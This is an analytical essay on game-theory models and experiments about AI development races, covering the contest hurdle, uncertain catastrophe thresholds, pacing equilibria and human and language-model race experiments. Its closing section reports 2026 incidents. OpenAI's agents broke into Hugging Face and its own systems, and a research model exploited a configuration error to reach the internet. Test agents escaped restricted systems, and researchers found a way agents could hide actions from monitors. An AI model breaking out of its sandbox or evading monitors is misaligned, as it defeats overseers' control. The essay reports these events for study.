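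Publication in practice would fall well short of Gan's ideal. If labs published after a delay, the lab that made a finding would keep its head start until then. A lab could also keep some research private, and foreign rivals outside any agreement could read whatever the others published. Releasing a finished model does not necessarily reveal how its developer built it. If auditors only monitored how much compute each lab used for safety, no lab's findings would reach its rivals, so the contest would continue.

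### How much of the answer is assumed

Gan did not observe how large a prize labs compete for or how strongly a head start affects who wins it. Instead, the sensitivity κ is set to the value that makes labs choose 50% in the model. The contest's part of the 8.3% hurdle is therefore whatever remains after subtracting impatience and the shared hazard. If labs also rushed for some reason outside the model, such as national pride or a wish to publish first, the calculation would count that as part of the prize. The remainder also determines only κ multiplied by π, so a small prize with a strong head-start effect would fit as well as a large prize with a weak one.

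Gan tests the results by changing one input at a time and refitting. When the contest is removed first, its share stays between 69% and 96%, and its average over both orders falls below half only when full-speed risk is 25%. These checks are less reassuring than they seem because refitting attributes to the contest whatever the other causes don't explain. The labs' speed is much less stable when only κ changes. If κ is halved, the labs choose 8% research and the probability of catastrophe is 49%. If it is doubled, they choose the 95% maximum and the probability is 81%. If the period at full speed is shorter than about 13 months, no value of κ leads the labs to choose the assumed 50%.

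There is some evidence about the assumed 50% research share. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) reports that, in one leading lab's 2026 accounts, at least 73% of compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. Raising the assumed research share to 75% changes little, and the contest's share stays at about 92% when the contest is removed first. But the accounts describe spending before the period in the model begins, and they don't show the motive, since a company with no rivals might also spend heavily on an unfinished product.

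The AI Futures Project offered its figures of 75% and 18 months "for the sake of example" and said it was highly uncertain about both takeoff speed and the difficulty of making AI safe. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, uses another of the project's figures, 40%, to calculate how much safety research protects against catastrophe. How much a month of delay helps depends on how productive that research is, which Gan acknowledges nobody has measured. If safety researchers learned nothing during a delay, waiting would only expose people to dangerous models for longer, and even the common rule would not slow the labs down.

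The calculation also leaves out harm to everyone except the labs. Gan's common rule maximizes the three labs' combined payoff, so the only harm a racing lab ignores in this calculation is the harm to its two rivals. The emissions example leaves no one out, because its three emitters suffer all the damage.

The racing hurdle is 33 times the common rule's, so a lab that counted a loss 33 times its own stake would choose the common rule's speed even with the contest at full strength. If its stake were $1 trillion, that loss would be $33 trillion, less than a third of one year's world output. Once labs counted losses on that scale, removing the contest as well would hardly lower the risk. The contest's share would therefore be close to zero if it were removed second, though still at least 84% if it were removed first. The average of the two shares falls below half even in Gan's most dangerous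 scenario.

### Measuring the strength of the contest

Researchers could estimate κ from data on model releases instead of fitting it. They could record how many months each lab led its closest rival and how much use each lab's model attracted once the rival had caught up. If κ is 0.075, a lab that arrived three months earlier should end up with about 1.25 times as much use as an otherwise equal rival. But better labs tend to release earlier and also attract customers for other reasons, so the most useful data would come from releases that companies had to postpone for reasons unrelated to quality.

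*Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) tracked daily model use from January to April 2025 on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can use hundreds of models. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February, use of its previous model fell, but use of competing models such as DeepSeek's showed no obvious drop. Many apps also used several models at once. This suggests a new model doesn't simply take its rivals' customers, though OpenRouter doesn't cover people who use ChatGPT directly.

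Other evidence about how long customers stay is mixed. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, found frequent turnover among the leading models, which points to a low κ, but they also found that most firms concentrate their use on a single model. *State of AI* (2026), another study of OpenRouter data, identifies "foundational cohorts", early users who stay with a model because it can do something they need. If such users are common, arriving first is worth more than turnover among the leaders suggests.

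Share prices could also help answer this, because a new competitor should reduce the value of companies competing for the same prize. In Gan's baseline, a fourth lab level with the others would reduce each one's stake by an eighth, from 200 to 175, before counting any added danger. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) compares price changes when the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model close to the best available, in July 2026. Futures tied to the value of OpenAI and Anthropic fell by 5.0% and 1.8%, while shares in the Chinese developers Zhipu AI and MiniMax fell by 35% and 17%.

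Taboga's explanation is that the Chinese developers sold similar models without the distribution, customer relationships and other products that protect larger companies. If so, the prize would depend on more than when each developer arrives. But the release coincided with company earnings reports, a wider fall in semiconductor shares and renewed fighting between the United States and Iran, and Taboga does not try to separate their effects.

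## Can a catastrophe that would hit everyone make stopping rational?

In Gan's model, labs keep racing even when they face a 75% chance of losing everything. This is partly because the danger grows gradually, so a lab that slows down alone becomes only somewhat safer. The labs' incentives would change if disaster struck at a definite threshold. Economists worked out the effect of such a threshold for climate change before anyone applied the idea to AI.

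### A cliff with a visible edge

In the earlier example, three emitters each released 8 units when acting alone and got a payoff of 0. If all three had released only 4 units, each would have got a payoff of 8. Now suppose that an ice sheet collapses if total emissions pass 12 units, and that the collapse lowers each emitter's payoff by a further 24.

| | Payoff without the cliff | Payoff with a cliff at 12 |
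|---|---|---|
| All hold to 4 | 8 | 8 |
| One releases 8 while the others hold to 4 (payoff of the one) | 16 | −8 |
| All release 8 | 0 | −24 |
| One holds to 4 while the others release 8 (payoff of the one) | −8 | −32 |

Without the cliff, an emitter gains 8 by breaking an agreement to emit only 4, but with the cliff it loses 16, which turns the prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma. This happens as long as the collapse would reduce each emitter's payoff by more than 8. But if the others are already emitting 8 each, one emitter cannot prevent the collapse, so it may as well emit 8 too.

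The cliff stops deterring emitters when nobody knows where it is. If it is equally likely to lie anywhere between 6 and 18, the average is still 12, but each further unit in that range adds a one-in-twelve chance of losing 24, an expected loss of 2. An emitter at 4 units gains 6 from its next unit and bears 2 of ordinary damage plus the expected loss of 2, so it emits more. By the time each emitter has reached 6 units, the total is 18 and the collapse is certain. With no further reason to hold back, they all return to 8. They end with −24 each, whereas stopping at 2 units each would have avoided the collapse for certain and left them with 6 each.

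In *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* (2013), Barrett concludes that if countries know the threshold for catastrophe, and avoiding the catastrophe is worth much more than it costs, a treaty only has to coordinate them. Uncertainty about how bad the catastrophe would be doesn't change this, but uncertainty about the threshold typically makes coordination collapse.

### The experiments

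Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested the idea with paid volunteers in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012). Players in groups of ten could each contribute up to 20 chips to a common pool. Ten of the chips cost €0.10 each and the other ten cost €1 each. Every chip in the pool paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the pool fell short of a threshold, everyone lost €15. Before contributing, players proposed a group target and made pledges, but neither was binding.

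With a known threshold of 150 chips, a group could succeed if each player gave all ten cheap chips and five expensive ones. This cost each player €6, and each got €7.50 back from the pool. A player who gave nothing would have saved the €6 but lost €15.75, including the reduced return from the pool. Everyone giving nothing was also an equilibrium, because one player's 20 chips could not reach 150.

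In another version, the threshold could lie anywhere from 100 to 200. Each expensive chip then cut the chance of disaster by at most one percentage point, which was worth €0.15 to its owner, and returned another €0.05 from the pool. A chip therefore cost €1 and was worth €0.20 to the person who bought it and €2 to the whole group of ten, which made the game a prisoner's dilemma.

Most groups that knew the threshold reached it. Making the size of the loss uncertain (between €10 and €20) did little harm. When the threshold was uncertain, cooperation collapsed, even though players had agreed on collective goals beforehand.

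In *Sensitivity of collective action to uncertainty about climate tipping points* (2014), Barrett and Dannenberg narrowed the range to find where behaviour would change. If the threshold lies between 145 and 155, an expensive chip is worth up to €1.55 to the player who gives it, which is more than it costs. If the threshold lies between 140 and 160, the chip is worth €0.80, which is less than it costs. Behaviour changed sharply between these two cases, with groups often avoiding the disaster when uncertainty was narrow but almost inevitably suffering it when uncertainty was wide.

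The stakes were small, and the only thing a player could gain by contributing less than the others was the money saved. Still, the result gives reason to doubt that fear of catastrophe will restrain AI developers. Researchers can describe the catastrophe in detail, but nobody knows the level of capability at which it begins. AI therefore looks more like the version of the game in which the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200.

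### Which dilemma do the superpowers face?

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a LessWrong post, sums up the usual case for racing as "if we don't build it, then they will", which treats the race as a prisoner's dilemma. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) accepts the premises behind that belief but concludes that states should not race. It assumes that artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI far beyond human ability, would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this. A rival that sees such an advantage coming might go to war to prevent it. Rushing also makes losing control of the system more likely, and a government that did control it could use it against its own people.

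If those dangers are large enough, a state would rather have both sides hold back than race alone, which makes the contest a trust dilemma. Katzke and Futerman describe this preference for mutual restraint as extreme but say a mild one would be enough to create the dilemma.

Their argument depends on what a state gains if it races and its rival does not. The danger of war does not fully determine that payoff, because a rival that is holding back may not notice in time that the other state is racing. A government might also value dominance more than its citizens do, and take a risk that they would refuse.

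The RAND model by Abraham and colleagues allows either answer. Two identical countries choose whether to hurry, taking account of what they earn along the way and how soon they expect AGI. The game is a prisoner's dilemma while the advantage of moving first exceeds the expected harm from losing control through haste. Once the expected harm is larger, mutual restraint becomes an equilibrium. Another RAND paper, Root (2026), *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, likewise finds that risks which accumulate as states develop AI could create conditions for cooperation. The disagreement is therefore largely about the size of the first-mover advantage and of the expected harm, neither of which anyone has measured.

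In a trust dilemma, a mistaken belief that the other side is racing can start the race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that China does not yet appear to be racing to superintelligence, but might feel compelled to if American officials keep saying that it is. In a prisoner's dilemma, correcting that belief would change nothing, because each side would race anyway.

### Where the dividing lines fall

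In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) calculate how bad a catastrophe has to be before a state stops racing. Two states each choose to race or to pause, with payoffs similar to Armstrong's. A state gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − W if its rival does. W is the winner's advantage, which replaces Armstrong's enmity, and at W = 1 the winner takes everything. If the winner loses control of its ASI, both states get −C, where C is the harm from losing control. C can be any size, whereas Armstrong's model in effect fixed it at 0.

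A state that pauses takes complete precautions and has a safety level of 1. A state that races has a safety level of 0.85, so if it wins there is a 15% chance of catastrophe. The 15% is a judgement based on surveys in which between 38% and 51% of AI researchers gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance.

In Roussel and colleagues' model, racing against a paused rival multiplies a state's odds of winning by e^(0.15/σ), where σ measures how much luck decides who wins. They describe σ as doubt about whether ASI is possible at all, but in their formulas somebody always builds it. Two equally capable states each have an even chance if both race or both pause. At σ = 0.1, racing alone multiplies a state's odds by about 4.5, which raises its chance of winning to 82%.

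The condition for pausing when the rival pauses is

C ≥ (W/0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) × (1 − P) − 1,

where P is the state's chance of winning if both make the same choice. The condition for pausing when the rival races is

C ≥ (0.85W/0.15) × (e^(0.15/σ) − 1) × (1 − P) − 1.

For equal states with W = 1 and σ = 0.1, these thresholds are 1.59 and 8.86. They divide the values of C into three ranges, and the table gives a state's expected payoff for one value of C in each.

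| Cost of lost control | Both pause | You race, rival pauses | You pause, rival races | Both race | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.28 | Both race |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.33 | −0.19 | −0.03 | Both race or both pause |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.04 | −1.08 | Both pause |

Roussel and colleagues call these outcomes preemption, trust and safe harmony. At a cost of 1, the states are in a prisoner's dilemma, and at 3 they are in a trust dilemma. At 10, pausing is better whatever the rival does, though only slightly if the rival races.

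A government's C is easier to judge as the risk it would accept in a gamble between victory and catastrophe if the alternative were certain defeat. With C at 1.59, it would accept up to a 39% chance of catastrophe, and with C at 8.86, only about 10%. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who warn that officials might tolerate "a double-digit risk of losing control" rather than fall behind. In this model, officials willing to run a risk just above 10% would still pause if they trusted the rival to, but officials willing to run a 40% risk would not.

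A smaller prize and more luck both make pausing easier.

| Winner's advantage (W) | Uncertainty (σ) | Both race if C is below | Both pause if C is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.59 | 8.86 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.81 | 5.91 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.76 | 2.16 |

A fourth outcome, subversion, appears when one state is well ahead. Suppose the leader would win 88% of the time if both made the same choice, with W = 1 and σ = 0.1. Both race if C is below 1.35, and both pause if it is above 3.56. Between those values, the leader pauses and the laggard races. At C = 2, racing raises the laggard's chance of winning from 12% to 38%, so racing is worth the added risk to the laggard but not to the leader. The trust dilemma disappears once the leader's chance of winning when both make the same choice passes about 79%, because the leader then pauses whenever the laggard is willing to.

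### A pause that still has a winner

When both states pause in this model, one of them still builds ASI, with full precautions and no risk. That is closer to an agreement to be careful than to the prohibition that Roussel and colleagues discuss. The same example can include a real halt if we assume that two equal states each get 0.5 when both stop and nobody builds ASI, and that a state that races against a stopped rival is certain to win.

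Racing alone now brings 0.85 − 0.15C, which is less than 0.5 once C exceeds 2.33. Mutual restraint is therefore still possible, but the threshold is higher than the 1.59 in the original model. A state whose rival is racing should still race too, however large C is. The chance of catastrophe is 15% whether one state races or both do, so joining adds no danger and gives the state an even chance of winning.

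In the original model, stopping alone made sense only because the state that paused might still win safely. If stopping means a real halt, no value of C makes both states stop regardless of what they expect each other to do, so they need trust at every level of danger.

Roussel and colleagues are more hopeful, arguing that governments' estimates of C are rising. They cite the 2023 open letters, opinion polls, the Bletchley summit and the new AI safety institutes. These show growing concern, but governments may also have raised their estimates of W, since the same years brought more talk of winning the AI race. A higher W would raise the thresholds, which are proportional to W apart from a subtracted 1. *The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay on the model from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, calls whether the conditions for a moratorium hold today "a separate question".

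### The suicide region

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) bases its theory on the fact that a shared catastrophe can have no effect on a player's decision. Two players choose when to deploy AGI. Whoever deploys first pays a fixed cost and takes most or all of the prize if the system is safe. If it is unsafe, both suffer equally.

Suppose that AGI is worth 25 to the winner and costs 10 to deploy, that a catastrophe would cost each player 100, and that the system has an 80% chance of being safe. The player that deploys first expects to gain 20 from the prize, lose 20 to catastrophe and pay 10 to deploy, for a total of −10. A player that lets its rival deploy gets no prize and bears the same risk, for a total of −20. Deploying is better by 10, even though it has an expected loss. Tan calls the range of prizes for which this happens the suicide region, which in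 this example runs from 12.5 to 37.5.

If the catastrophe causes a loss of 200 instead, deploying first is worth −30 and letting the rival deploy is worth −40. Deploying is still better by 10, so the decision is the same. The suicide region now runs from 12.5 to 62.5, because the prize has to be much larger before deploying brings a net gain. Tan concludes that a worse catastrophe deters no one and only widens the range in which players deploy at a loss. He also expects smaller warning disasters to have no effect, since the winner would still take everything.

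Sharing the prize removes the effect. If the loser receives 40%, the player that deploys first in the original example gets −18 and the player that waits gets −12, so neither wants to go first. According to Tan's formula, 40% is also the share at which players would deploy no earlier than a planner who cared about both players. The required share rises towards half as the catastrophe gets worse.

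Tan's comparison leaves out a third possibility, that neither player deploys. Each then gets 0, which is better than −10.

| Cost of catastrophe to each | Neither deploys | You deploy first | Your rival deploys first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | −10 | −20 |
| 200 | 0 | −30 | −40 |

A player that expects its rival to hold back does best to hold back too. The suicide region is therefore the bad equilibrium of a trust dilemma, in which each player accelerates because it expects the other to. Tan openly assumes this expectation. Unlike Abraham and colleagues, who study the choice before a race begins, he takes the rival's acceleration as given once the race is under way. On that assumption, he is right that the size of the catastrophe does not matter. But it matters a great deal to players who have some hope of stopping together, because doubling it triples the loss from accelerating first.

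### Slowing down while watching each other

A race in which players can change speed and observe each other falls between these extremes. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, models such a race between two firms. Safety research advances at a steady rate, slower than the firms' top speed. While the more advanced firm is ahead of safety research, a disaster could end both firms' profits. The firms can race at top speed or pace themselves, advancing only as fast as safety research does.

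In an invented example, a year of development at top speed raises a firm's own profits at a rate of 40% a year and lowers its rival's at 20%. Safety advances at half of top speed, so a firm that keeps pace with safety develops at half speed. If both firms pace, each gives up 10 percentage points of profit growth, half the difference between 40 and 20. A firm that paces while its rival races gives up 20 points, half of 40, because the rival's progress hurts it as much as before. The table also assumes that the firms discount future profits at 25% a year and that the chance of disaster is constant whenever either firm is ahead of safety.

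| Hazard per year ahead of safety | Value of a firm if both race | Value of a firm if both pace | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10 | 6.7 | Racing |
| 15% | 5 | 6.7 | Racing or pacing |
| 25% | 3.3 | 6.7 | Pacing |

(The values are multiples of the firm's current yearly profit.)

At a hazard of 5%, pacing gives up more growth than avoiding the danger is worth, even if both firms do it, so neither would want an agreement to pace or keep to one. At 15%, both firms would be better off if both paced, because each would give up 10 points of growth to avoid a hazard of 15. But a firm convinced that its rival will always race would have to give up 20 points of growth to avoid the same hazard, so it races as well.

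When the hazard is 25%, racing is no longer an equilibrium. A firm that is slightly ahead of its rival and level with safety can remove the danger for a while by slowing down, because if it speeds up, only its own system gets ahead of safety. The leader gives up 20 points of growth to avoid a 25% hazard, which is worthwhile even though the rival keeps racing and narrows the gap.

This differs from Tan's result because the leader's restraint reduces the danger. In his model, if one player holds back, the rival deploys immediately. Here the rival is behind and needs time to catch up, and once it has caught up, it faces the same choice.

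Firms also have to start pacing early. If two evenly matched firms are already ahead of safety, they must stop until safety catches up, and they remain exposed to disaster while they wait. In the example, firms would wait up to about 1.3 years at a hazard of 15% and up to about 2.5 years at 25%. Faster safety research makes restraint easier because firms give up less growth. If safety advanced at 80% of top speed instead of 50%, pacing would become possible at a hazard of 4%, and racing would no longer be an equilibrium above 8%.

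### Hidden capabilities

Firms often use new models internally for some time before releasing them. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a fixed delay before a firm's progress becomes visible and starts to earn money. A firm that breaks an agreement to pace can race unseen until the delay is over. Its rival will race once it finds out, but the rival can never close the cheat's lead because both firms have the same top speed.

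At a hazard of 15%, the firms in the example can sustain pacing if the delay is no longer than about four years. At 11%, just above the level at which pacing becomes possible, the limit is about eight months. If the hazard is high enough to rule out the racing equilibrium, the length of the delay doesn't matter, because a firm would not want to race even in secret. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside a company could shorten the delay.

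The model probably overstates how much secrecy harms an agreement. In the model, a hidden system poses no danger until its release, so cheating brings extra profits and extra risk at the same time. But systems can do harm during development. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. If the risk comes before the profits, cheating is less attractive, but it is also more dangerous to the rival, which doesn't know it is exposed.

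### When rivals disagree about the risk

So far, both sides have had the same view of the danger. Roussel and colleagues leave differing beliefs to future work, but their payoffs can be used to work out an example. Suppose two equal states face a winner-take-all prize with σ = 0.1, and one puts the cost of lost control at 1 while the other puts it at 3. The more optimistic state races whatever its rival does. The more cautious state would pause if its rival shared its view, but against this rival it does better by racing, with a payoff of −0.03 compared with −0.19 for pausing. So both race, just as they would if neither were worried.

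If the cautious state puts the cost at 10, it pauses anyway. The optimist then wins 82% of the time, and the chance of catastrophe is about 12%, compared with 15% in a full race. The cautious state gives up most of its chance of winning to reduce the danger by about a fifth.

Barrett and Dannenberg's players coped well with uncertainty about the size of the loss, but they all faced the same uncertainty. A separate problem arises when developers hold firm beliefs that differ, and it grows with the number of developers. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* calls this the unilateralist's curse, in which the least cautious developer may decide the outcome for everyone. If each of five developers has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system to be safe, the chance that at least one of them will build it is 41%. Real developers read the same research, so their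 errors are unlikely to be independent and the true figure would be lower.

Fear can also make a developer hurry if it thinks its rival is more careless than it is. Tan calls this the saviour premium. In his example, a player believes that its own system has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's only 70%. Deploying first is still worth −10, but letting the rival deploy is worth −30 instead of −20. The player would rather go first however small the prize, to keep the rival from doing so. Doubling the harm from the catastrophe now strengthens this motive, so the players who fear the catastrophe most have the most reason to hurry. Both players can believe the other is more careless, but at least one must be wrong.

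Fudenberg and Koh's firms avoid these problems because both observe exactly how far safety has advanced. Real developers would have to agree on how far it has advanced before they could pace themselves by it. If one firm thought safety research was six months further along than its rival thought, it could keep to the agreed pace by its own estimate and still appear to the rival to have broken it. In the equilibrium that relies on the threat of renewed racing, the rival would then race.

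## Do people and companies race as the models predict?

The models so far assume that every party works out its best reply to the others and plays it. Economists have mostly tested that assumption for contests in laboratories, where they can record effort directly. In real contests, outsiders see only the results, which depend on ability and luck as well as effort.

### Contest experiments

Most of these experiments use a Tullock contest with a decisiveness of 1. Each participant receives some money, spends part of it to improve their chance of winning a prize, and keeps the rest. If n people compete for a prize worth v, each spends v(n − 1)/n² in the Nash equilibrium. Three people competing for 100 should spend about 22 each, or 67 in total.

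Sheremeta (2018), in *Experimental Research on Contests*, reports that participants in 30 such experiments typically spent 72% more than the equilibrium amount. At that rate, the three contestants would spend about 38 each, or 115 in total, to win a prize of 100. Participants in some of the experiments lost money on average.

One explanation is that people enjoy winning for its own sake. Sheremeta tested this by having people compete first for money and then for no prize. Those who spent money just to be named the winner also spent more when there was a prize. Other researchers blame mistakes, impulsiveness, or a wish to do better than the other players rather than simply to earn more. If people enjoy winning, a model that counts only the prize money will underestimate how hard they compete.

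*Overbidding and heterogeneous behavior in contest experiments* (Chowdhury and Marini, 2024) reanalysed the same 30 studies. Each additional contestant raised overspending by about 20 percentage points. Overspending was also about 45 points higher when people played only once than when they played repeatedly against changing opponents, probably because they had no chance to learn. A race to AGI might also offer no practice rounds. But all the one-off results came from the United States, and Chowdhury and Marini say their analysis is not a full meta-analysis.

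A newer experiment, *Feedback in Dynamic Contests* (2025), had people bid for a prize in two stages. About 10% of the time, a player's total bid exceeded the value of the prize, which should never happen in equilibrium. Some players may have bid too much in the first stage and then kept bidding to justify what they had spent. Players also bid nothing in either stage more often than theory predicts.

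The theory is better at predicting the direction of change. According to Sheremeta, total effort rises with the size of the prize and the number of contestants, weaker contestants cut back against stronger ones, and everyone tries less when luck matters more. Overspending also depends on the type of contest. People don't always overspend in two-player all-pay contests, so the 72% figure may not apply to a very decisive race.

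AI developers are groups, and a member of a group can leave the work to colleagues. Even so, Sheremeta reports more overspending in contests between groups than between individuals. Members seem to want their side to win, and they contribute more to a common effort than self-interest would suggest. Competition may therefore reduce free-riding within a company while making the race between companies worse.

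### An AI race with human players

Participants in those contests risked only their own money. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) added a choice between speed and safety. Of the 471 people recruited online, 340 finished, and the data cover 173 two-player races.

Each player ran an imaginary company. In every round, both players chose at the same time between safe development, which moved their company forward 1 step, and unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps. Unsafe development also paid more in each round. Two safe players earned 1 each and two unsafe players earned 2 each. If they chose differently, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe player 0.6. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The company ahead at the end won 100,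 worth £2, and tied companies split the prize.

A winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything it had earned. The chance of a setback was the fraction of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60%, a winner that had been unsafe in half the rounds faced a 30% risk.

The table gives the expected earnings of players who make the same choice in every round, and compares predicted with actual behaviour. Its figures are from *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026). The predictions come from an evolutionary model in which players tend to copy strategies that earn more. The last column covers choices from the second round onwards.

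| Maximum setback risk | Each, if both are always safe | Each, if both are always unsafe | Always unsafe against always safe | Unsafe choices predicted | Unsafe choices by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 99% | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 98% | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 2% | 56% |

At a maximum risk of 10%, two unsafe players earn slightly more than two safe ones, so there is no dilemma. At 60% and 90%, two safe players earn far more than two unsafe ones, and a player who was always unsafe would earn less than 59 even against a safe rival.

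Safe play is still fragile, because a lead of half a step wins the whole prize. In a nine-round race against a rival who always plays safe, a player who is unsafe just once finishes ahead, with only a 10% risk of a setback even when the maximum risk is 90%. That player's expected payoff is about 99, compared with 59 for always playing safe. Always playing safe is therefore never an equilibrium in the paper's model, which compares four simple strategies. When the maximum risk is 10% or 60%, the equilibrium is to be unsafe in almost every round. When it is 90%, the equilibrium is to start safe and then copy the rival's last choice.

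People were less reckless than predicted at the two lower risks and far more reckless at the highest. Fernández Domingos and Han had expected more safe play at 90% than at 60%, but found no difference. They then added the 10% group, which chose unsafe development somewhat more often. However, they recruited that group months later, and 69% of it came from South Africa, compared with 23% of the 60% group and 43% of the 90% group. Once the analysis allowed for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk, the differences between the groups were no longer statistically significant.

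People chose the unsafe option close to half the time, the rate expected from random choice. The evolutionary model fits their choices best when a strategy's earnings only weakly influence whether others copy it.

### Copying the rival

The clearest pattern was that players imitated their rivals. A player's odds of being unsafe were roughly twice as high if the rival had been unsafe in the previous round. Players' willingness to gamble, measured in a separate task before the race, did not predict their choices.

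The evidence that falling behind made players reckless is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just played safe, those who were ahead played safe more often, but this result was significant in one version of the analysis and not in another. When a player had just been unsafe and the rival safe, players who were ahead played safe slightly less often. Unsafe choices also put players ahead, which makes it hard to separate the effect of a lead from its cause. Fernández Domingos and Han describe these findings as exploratory.

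A player who is behind in this game has good reason to choose unsafe development, because it pays more in each round and only a winner can suffer a setback. Laggards in the patent races had to pay for extra effort, but here a player who is sure to lose gives up nothing by developing unsafely.

Coming second can be better than winning. If the maximum risk is 90% and one player is always unsafe while the other starts safe and then copies, the unsafe player wins by half a step after nine rounds. The winner's expected payoff is about 12, while the other player keeps about 17 with no risk. If the winner's setback wiped out both players, the other player's expected payoff would be only about 2.

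Because the game has no shared hazard, it shows how people weigh a prize against a danger to themselves, but not whether fear of a common catastrophe would make them stop. Barrett and Dannenberg's volunteers faced a shared loss but no prize for finishing ahead. An experiment with both a prize and a shared loss would come closer to the AI race as economists usually describe it.

### Language models in the same race

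Pham and colleagues had seven language models play the game against copies of themselves. They compared each model's first five rounds, taken from 60 sets of choices, with those of the 340 people.

| Player | Unsafe choices in the first five rounds |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73% to 83% |

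GPT-5.4-nano's average is close to the human one. But the rival's last move, the best predictor of what people did next, was of little use in predicting what GPT-5.4-nano did. Claude Opus 5 chose the unsafe option in nearly every decision at the lowest risk and in almost none at the highest, so it came closer than people did to the predicted switch.

The models' choices also depended heavily on their instructions. When the prompt described the company's executive as a risk-taker rather than as very cautious, unsafe play rose by between 50 and 98 percentage points, depending on the model. The effect of extra competitors was less clear. In races of three, four and five players, GPT-5-nano was unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, so it didn't become steadily more reckless as rivals joined. (Adding players also changed the payoffs and the length of the prompt.)

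The models may not have understood the game. The researchers tested comprehension on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, but not on the seven models in the table. The smaller model recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17% of the time. The game results are better evidence of how prompts affect language models than of how a company would behave.

### Safeguards that depend on rivals

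Companies can state in advance how they will react to competitors. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out how the company tests its models for dangerous abilities and what safeguards they need. In April 2025, OpenAI added that it might adjust its requirements if another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. According to Liberal.gr's *Η OpenAI θα αλλάξει τους μηχανισμούς ασφαλείας* (2025), a Greek account of TechCrunch's reporting, OpenAI would do this only if it first confirmed that the risks had changed, admitted the adjustment publicly, and judged that it did not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

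Version 3.0 of Anthropic's equivalent document, the Responsible Scaling Policy, took effect in February 2026. Semafor (February 2026), in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, reported that Anthropic had dropped an earlier pledge to pause development whenever safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

OpenAI's clause depends on what a rival does, so it resembles the strategy of starting safe and then copying the rival. It could come from a developer that wants to win, but it also makes sense even if there is no prize for winning. In the ice sheet example, an emitter has no reason to keep its emissions low once the others have made the collapse certain. Likewise, if a dangerous system is already on the market, OpenAI's restraint may protect the public less. The condition about overall risk suggests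 that OpenAI had this argument in mind.

Anthropic's policy depends on how close a rival is, which points more clearly to a contest. In the race-to-the-precipice model, a leader that knows its rivals' capabilities also takes precautions only in proportion to its lead. In a commons model, a lead doesn't affect precautions this way.

These are statements of policy, though, and a company may just want to keep its options open. They also don't show how often the conditions will apply. If several developers follow rules like OpenAI's, one careless release could lead each of them to relax its safeguards, much as one unsafe choice often led to another in the experiment.

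### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI's summer pause followed its agents' break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, in July 2026. On 20 July, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, OpenAI discovered that agents had also compromised its own research systems, and it shut down a service it used for training. In OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, the company said it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. (Reinforcement learning uses feedback to improve a model's behaviour.)

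OpenAI also held back its largest planned training run of this kind while smaller runs went ahead. The company stressed in *pacing our model development* that this was "not a pause on all research, training, or customer-facing products". The largest run started again on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026).

OpenAI estimated that monitoring under the new safeguards used about 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. It also said that securing its research systems had been very expensive and had caused great delay. Some work remained on hold until OpenAI could move it to safer systems, and the company gave safety research priority.

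The autumn pause was shorter but covered more of OpenAI's most advanced work. In September, a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and using them internally for 11 days, resuming on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had AI agents try to break out of its restricted systems. Some escaped and reached the internet through previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI then fixed.

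The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI resumed training without internet access. It also reports that the outside safety groups METR and Redwood Research had found a weakness that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. The groups had not verified OpenAI's repairs when they published their findings on 22 October.

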